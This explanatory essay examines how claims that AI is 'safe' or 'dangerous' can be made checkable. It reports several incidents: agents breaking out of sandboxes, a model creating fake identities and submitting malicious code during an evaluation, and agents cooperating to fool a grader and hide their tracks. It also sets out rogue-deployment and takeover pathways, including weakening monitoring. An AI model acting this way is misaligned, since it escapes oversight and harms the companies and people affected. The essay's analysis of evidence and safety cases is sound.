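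Like OpenAI's agents, Claude models have overstepped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which they got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience, because a model that thinks its target is imaginary may think it is following instructions. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

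A case from Britain looks worse. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

### Whether disobedient agents could take over

Earlier in 2026 METR had studied something closer to the incapacity claim. It examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March. METR wanted to know whether they were able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working although no human knows about it or has agreed to it, and whether they had a motive and a chance to do so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue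 deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

This is the best direct support for the incapacity claim. Agents that can't protect a small hidden operation from the company that runs them are far from able to rule humanity. But the conclusion that the agents plausibly had a motive weakens the obedience claim, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The study's design also let any company withdraw without METR announcing it, and a company with alarming results would have had a reason to do so.

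Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, is more worried. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the incident went from that earlier cheating towards a takeover, not the probability of one. The earlier cases typically involved single agents that altered a test or looked at an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents cooperated on long projects and tried to cover their tracks.

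Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to them, they might come to control the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on its systems.

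The halfway mark seems doubtful, because hiding inside a company is much easier than commanding a country's armed forces. The later steps also require people to keep delegating work to systems they can no longer check. Cotra's point about warnings is stronger. In July the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people. If later agents try to hide from people, a year without incidents will be less reassuring than it would be now.

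### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic ran the model in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

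The large drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent suggests that developers can reduce this kind of disobedience without giving up capability. But 3.1 percent is still about one scenario in 32, so even here the obedience claim is not strictly true. Applying the rate to ordinary use would be a mistake, because sandboxes there are presumably stronger and the model may have less reason to leave them.

Anthropic also cautioned that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the true rate is above 3.1 percent, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it does.

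The rating is little evidence that the model is incapable of harm. A model with dangerous abilities could still receive a low rating because it has little tendency to do harm, or because its developer would probably catch it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached one of its separate thresholds for autonomy.

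"Low" also doesn't cover every danger from the model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, must apply for access. Anthropic evidently thinks some people could do serious damage with a model that is unlikely to do any on its own initiative.

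### Two dangers under the name "loss of control"

Much of the research on takeover uses the phrase "loss of control", which covers both active and passive kinds. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that some researchers use the phrase to mean the sudden breakout of a powerful, misaligned system from a laboratory, while others mean a society's gradual dependence on AI.

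The official definitions also differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The European definition requires only that people lose the ability to direct a system reliably, while both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* also require that people have little or no prospect of regaining control. Under the 2026 wording, a case can qualify even if everyone knows how to regain control but nobody can afford to do it.

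The choice of definition affects how the Hugging Face incident is classified. For several days OpenAI was not reliably directing hundreds of its own agents, which arguably meets the European definition. The incident meets neither version of the international definition, because most of the activity was over within a week.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.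 The July incident was probably a deviation.

The scale is useful because it gives people different terms for a botched test and the end of humanity. But Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scale has no obvious place for a future in which everyone survives under permanent machine rule, or one in which people have handed over their decisions and can't take them back.

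*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which first appeared in June 2026, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people might be able to command an AI system without getting what they need, just as a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply.

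Under this definition, a speaker has to say who has lost control and of what. In July, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents and Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems, while most of humanity went on setting and achieving its goals as before. But the definition is so broad that "loss of control" no longer describes anything specific to AI. People have been losing control in this sense for a very long time, as the paper acknowledges.

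A newspaper might report the review by Uuk and colleagues under the headline "Scientists find only weak evidence that humans will lose control of AI". The review covers only unintended active loss of control, in which an AI system seeks power, and leaves out passive loss of control. An example of passive loss would be a ministry that lets software decide who receives disability benefits, and whose staff have stopped checking the decisions because there are too many. None of the 19 studies tested for anything like that. A reader worried about such a case would still take comfort from the headline, because "lose control" describes the ministry at least as well as it describes an AI rebellion. Many readers would also take "weak evidence" to mean "unlikely".

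### How quickly "current" goes out of date

"Current AI" means whatever systems exist when somebody uses the phrase, so a true claim about it can become false as the systems change. Noah Smith narrowed his argument about LLMs to chatbots after about three years. More recent claims have lasted much less time.

The review by Uuk and colleagues covers models that were already a generation behind when it appeared, as they acknowledge. Situational awareness was the only one of the eight properties on which the evidence leaned against the danger. About a year later, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5.2 often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Voicing suspicion is only part of situational awareness, so this doesn't prove the review's finding wrong, even for newer models. Still, anyone who quoted that finding in November 2026 as if it described current AI would have misled people.

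Anthropic's ratings changed faster. In April 2026 it judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 24 July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. On 1 September, when Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light.

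A reassuring claim can also turn out to have been false from the start. One of the four incidents involving Claude happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August. That spring, someone who had read everything published on the subject could still have wrongly said that no Claude model had ever broken into a real company's systems.

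## How to state each claim so that it can be checked

Adding a date keeps a claim about "current AI" from becoming outdated, but the words "safe" and "dangerous" also leave out who might be harmed, by what, and how badly. Listeners fill in these details themselves, so two people can agree that AI is safe while thinking of different dangers.

### What "safe" and "risk" leave out

Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, compare three sentences: "The child is safe", "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe". Evans and Green (2006), in *Cognitive Linguistics*, explain them by imagining a child playing on a beach. The first sentence means that nothing will harm the child. The second means that the child is unlikely to come to harm on the beach, not that nothing will harm the beach. The third means that the shovel won't hurt the child. So "safe"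 can describe a possible victim, a place or a possible cause of injury. Fauconnier and Turner conclude that the word "prompts us to evoke scenarios of danger" rather than assigning a property to anything, and the listener chooses a scenario that suits the noun and the occasion.

Even a sentence with a single noun can have many readings. Evans and Green give six for "The beach is safe", including that the sea has no jellyfish, that there are no pickpockets, and that the beach has escaped an oil spill. "AI is safe" is at least as open to interpretation. Saba told his fictional aunt to sleep well because AI cannot plan to annihilate anyone, which helps only if that was what worried her.

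Compound words have the same problem. Fauconnier and Turner (2003) point out in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* that "dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishing didn't harm dolphins, while "shark-safe" swimming means that sharks can't harm the swimmers. Similarly, "AI safety" usually means protecting people from AI, but it could also mean protecting AI systems from hackers.

"Risk" also leaves details unstated, though it seems more technical. The linguist Charles Fillmore and the lexicographer Sue Atkins analysed the word in 1992, and *Frame Integration, Head Switching, and Translation* (Hasegawa, Ohara and colleagues, 2016), which Fillmore co-wrote, builds on that work. In this account, a protagonist chooses an action that may bring some harm and so endangers an asset, something the protagonist values. A speaker rarely mentions all of these. If we hear that a man risked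 his health, we know that the speaker thinks he did something that might damage it, but not whether he smoked or nursed the sick.

In this account, the harm falls on the person who chose the action. That fits the smoker better than an AI company, whose decisions can endanger people who had no part in them. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Anyone who claims that "AI is a risk worth taking" therefore needs to add, at least, who is taking the risk and who will suffer if it goes wrong.

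### Safety depends on where a model is used

A model is the trained system, apart from the product and organization around it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Their best example of why is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask is about general biology, so a model could be sure of not helping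 only if it refused to help with any bioengineering.

*AI safety is not a model property* allows exceptions. For example, it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements on either side, since some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its setting.

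Anthropic's sandbox tests support the reply, because Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. If the tests were otherwise alike, most of that difference must come from the models. But both models were tested in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, so the results aren't facts about the models alone, and a useful claim has to name both the model and the setting.

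### How experts fill the gaps

Experts also fill the gaps differently. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and Field found two clusters of belief.

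Field calls the first view "AI as a controllable tool". People who held it tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The second view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

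The first cluster looks very much as if people inferred "no catastrophe" from "no takeover", but a correlation can't show that anybody did, since the same people may have had separate reasons for thinking misuse and structural damage unlikely. The statements also didn't specify which catastrophes they covered, which may be why 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but some of these people may have been thinking of a different catastrophe each time.

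Field also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. The published answers include these:

- that AI will eventually destroy humans
- that catastrophe is impossible
- that the most pressing risk is evil AI, when it is really "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways"
- that the danger comes from rogue AI, and not from slow structural harms that accumulate
- that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs

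The answers show that one short question made some experts think of takeover and others of companies' behaviour or damage to society. Field selected the answers, so they don't show how common each view is.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme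 in which Field did the survey.

### What a change of wording does to an estimate

The largest survey of this kind dates from the autumn of 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each answering one of three versions of the question.

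| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions, but with samples of this size, the three-point gap between the means is unlikely to be chance. In 2022 the same two versions produced the same medians, and their means were nearly five points apart. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Someone who quotes "10 percent" from this survey and someone who quotes "5 percent" may each think the other has misread it.

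All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the figures is an estimate of extinction alone. The figures also reflect views from before AI agents could do much, and only 15 percent of those invited took part.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will surpass people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but didn't reach 50 percent for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap of nearly 70 years. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds of other improbable events.

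*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, who answered a version of the first question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The median was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. The new wording can't explain all of the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had improved a lot in the two years between the surveys. Anyone who reports a median without the question and the group leaves out most of what produced it.

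### Eight things to specify

A claim about AI's dangers is much easier to check if the speaker specifies eight things.

1. *Systems and date.* "AI" may mean the chatbots on sale today, models that companies use only internally, or a superintelligence that nobody has built. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, reviewed 74 documents that classify AI risks, and 27 of them never explicitly defined the kind of AI they were about.
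2. *Source of the harm.* The speaker should say whether the harm comes from an AI system's own aims, from people misusing it, or from changes that nobody intended. Slattery and colleagues classify risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. This item does most to keep the no-takeover claim apart from the no-catastrophe claim.
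3. *Who is harmed.* It might be the user, workers in one occupation, the citizens of one country or everyone alive. AI could make a country richer on average and still ruin its translators.
4. *Severity.* A number of deaths or a sum of money is easiest to check, but neither would register a bloodless dictatorship. For that, the speaker needs to say what people would lose and whether they could get it back.
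5. *Probability.* "AI could cause a catastrophe" is true even if the chance is one in a billion. Severity is no substitute. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86 percent of respondents said "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, but the answers couldn't show whether they thought it especially likely or especially disastrous.
6. *Time span.* A danger with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening within twenty years (1 − 0.99²⁰).
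7. *Safeguards assumed.* A model may be harmless behind its developer's filters and dangerous without them. A forecast should also say whether governments act.
8. *Compared with what.* Like Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor want people to measure marginal risk, and they count existing AI models as part of the baseline. By this standard, they and their colleagues found that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. That was in 2024, and the first finding may not hold for agents that can carry out an attack themselves.

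A listener can ask about any of the eight that a speaker leaves out. Nobody will put all eight into a headline, and a speaker who specifies them all can still be wrong.

### Precision in surveys and laws

The 2026 survey of 272 experts covers most of the list. It defines a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy. The experts estimated the probability of such an outcome from each of 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030, both if the world carries on as usual and if it takes pragmatic precautions. In the first case, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

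Even these numbers are easy to misuse. The highest listed probability of catastrophe among the five most severe risks was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. A loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, so this figure is not the probability of a million deaths. The category also includes malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so the figure is not the probability of a takeover. "Severe" harm ends at a loss of $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion seems to fit neither definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the thresholds may not match, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

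The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the 2023 survey, the mean for the first version of the question was three times the median. Comparing the mean of 21.5 percent with the old median of 5 percent would greatly exaggerate how much opinion had changed, even if the questions had been the same.

Laws have to be more exact than surveys because companies need to know what they must report. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to assess "catastrophic risk". As enacted, the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (roughly, one of the most powerful) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level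 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

That covers some forms of misuse and some routes to takeover. The phrase "single incident" excludes most slow damage, however large. The definition would not cover AI putting ten million people out of work over five years, or the imaginary state that gradually stops needing its citizens. It would probably also exclude a bloodless coup with obedient robots, since humans would command the robots and nobody would have to die.

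New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come about through one of the same four kinds of weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The wording didn't require a single incident, so smaller harms might have added up to the threshold. But they still had to involve a weapon or a crime, so harm from a company replacing its clerks with software wouldn't have counted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

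The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Of the four risks, harmful manipulation comes closest to structural damage, because it includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Even if a company found all four risks acceptable, it would not have shown that its models couldn't contribute to mass unemployment or help a few people gain extreme power.

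The narrow definitions can still be good law, because a duty to report needs a trigger that a company can recognize, and no company could report gradual disempowerment within 15 days. But compliance with such a law is not evidence for the no-catastrophe claim.

### Tying a claim to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. They start with one claim and break it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that others can check.

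Suppose an AI company wants to show that for the next six months, a certain agent working inside the company will not be able to set up a hidden copy of itself that survives for more than a day. The safety case might make three supporting claims:

1. The agent can't copy itself to a computer that staff don't monitor. As evidence, the company tells the agent to try as hard as it can, and it fails.
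2. If the agent did make a copy, the monitoring would catch it within a day. As evidence, staff plant fake copies and count how many the monitoring finds.
3. The agent was not hiding its abilities in the first test. As evidence, outside researchers train it specifically to succeed, and it still fails.

If the monitoring finds only 60 percent of the planted copies, everyone can see which part of the argument is weak and how much depends on the other parts. If the company gives the agent new tools in the third month, the first claim needs a new test. With only the claim "our agent is safe", nobody would have had a reason to check how well the monitoring works or whether the new tools change the result.

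A safety case covers only the dangers its writers think of. OpenAI meant the agents in its July 2026 hacking test to work alone. A safety case would have had to state and support that assumption, and a reviewer might then have asked whether the agents had some way to communicate. But the writers and the reviewer might still not have thought of a message board. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the argument. The imaginary safety case above covers only one form of takeover risk, so it would be no reassurance about what customers might do with the agent.

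### Four statements rewritten

The rewritten versions below commit the speakers to much more than they said. Any number without a source is invented, and each version is one of several that a person could reasonably defend.

Donald Trump told a technology conference that "the robots will not be taking over". A version that someone could check might be:

> If developers keep at least their current monitoring, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI agents that existed on 1 December 2026 will gain lasting control over humanity against its will before the end of 2028. Without such agents, the chance would be zero.

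An actual takeover would be very strong evidence against the claim, but it would come too late to be useful. Earlier evidence could come from inside the AI companies. METR thought the agents of early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. 1 in 1,000 would start to look much too low if investigators found that one of these agents had kept a hidden deployment running despite a company's serious efforts to remove it, or that an agent had copied itself to outside computers and was earning the money to pay for them. The claim doesn't cover models released in 2027, so the speaker would have to defend it again for those.

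Casado called AI "tremendously safe". This covers so many dangers that it needs several sentences, and the one about engineered diseases might be:

> Until the end of 2028, the chatbots on general sale on 1 December 2026, with their makers' safeguards in place, will increase by less than 10% the chance that someone deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The comparison is with a world in which attackers have only search engines and textbooks.

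Researchers could test this claim in a controlled trial by giving some beginners a chatbot and others only the internet, and asking both groups to carry out the practical steps with a harmless organism. If the chatbot group succeeded several times as often, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized a biological study by OpenAI because it tested only whether people could find information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment. A good trial would therefore also test whether participants could obtain these. Evidence that ordinary users could easily bypass the safeguards would also weaken the claim. The claim doesn't cover models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from those.

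When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within a decade already supplies a severity, a probability and a time span. The rest might be:

> If AI companies keep the safeguards they had in December 2026 and no government stops them, there is more than a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2036, AI systems more capable than today's will kill everyone in pursuit of aims nobody gave them. If AI development stopped now, the chance would be below 1 percent.

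Survival until 2036 would be weak evidence against this claim, because if the true chance were just over 10 percent, humanity would survive almost nine times in ten. Better evidence would be several generations of much more capable models in which outside researchers, with access to the models' internals, found only the aims that the developers intended. The models would also have to behave just as well when they didn't suspect a test. It would also count against the claim if progress stopped for a long time well short of the abilities a takeover needs. The speaker's second sentence needs its own evidence, because if existing models could already kill everyone, stopping development would help less than the speaker thinks.

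People who fear gradual disempowerment sometimes say that AI will make ordinary people powerless. The economic part of that might be:

> If Congress passes no major new tax or income scheme, there is at least a 90 percent chance that by the end of 2036, AI systems doing what their owners ask will have pushed labour's share of American GDP below 40 percent and left most wage earners poorer than they would have been without AI.

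This is the easiest of the four to refute, because the speaker claims to be nearly certain of something that economists already measure. If labour's share is still near 60 percent at the end of 2036, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If it has hardly moved by 2032, even though AI does much of the country's office work, the speaker should be less confident. A fall below 40 percent would not prove the claim by itself, since economists would also have to show that AI caused the fall and that it left most wage earners worse off. People could keep their incomes and still lose their say in how the country is run. Someone who fears that would need a different measure, such as how often a change of government still leads to a change of policy.
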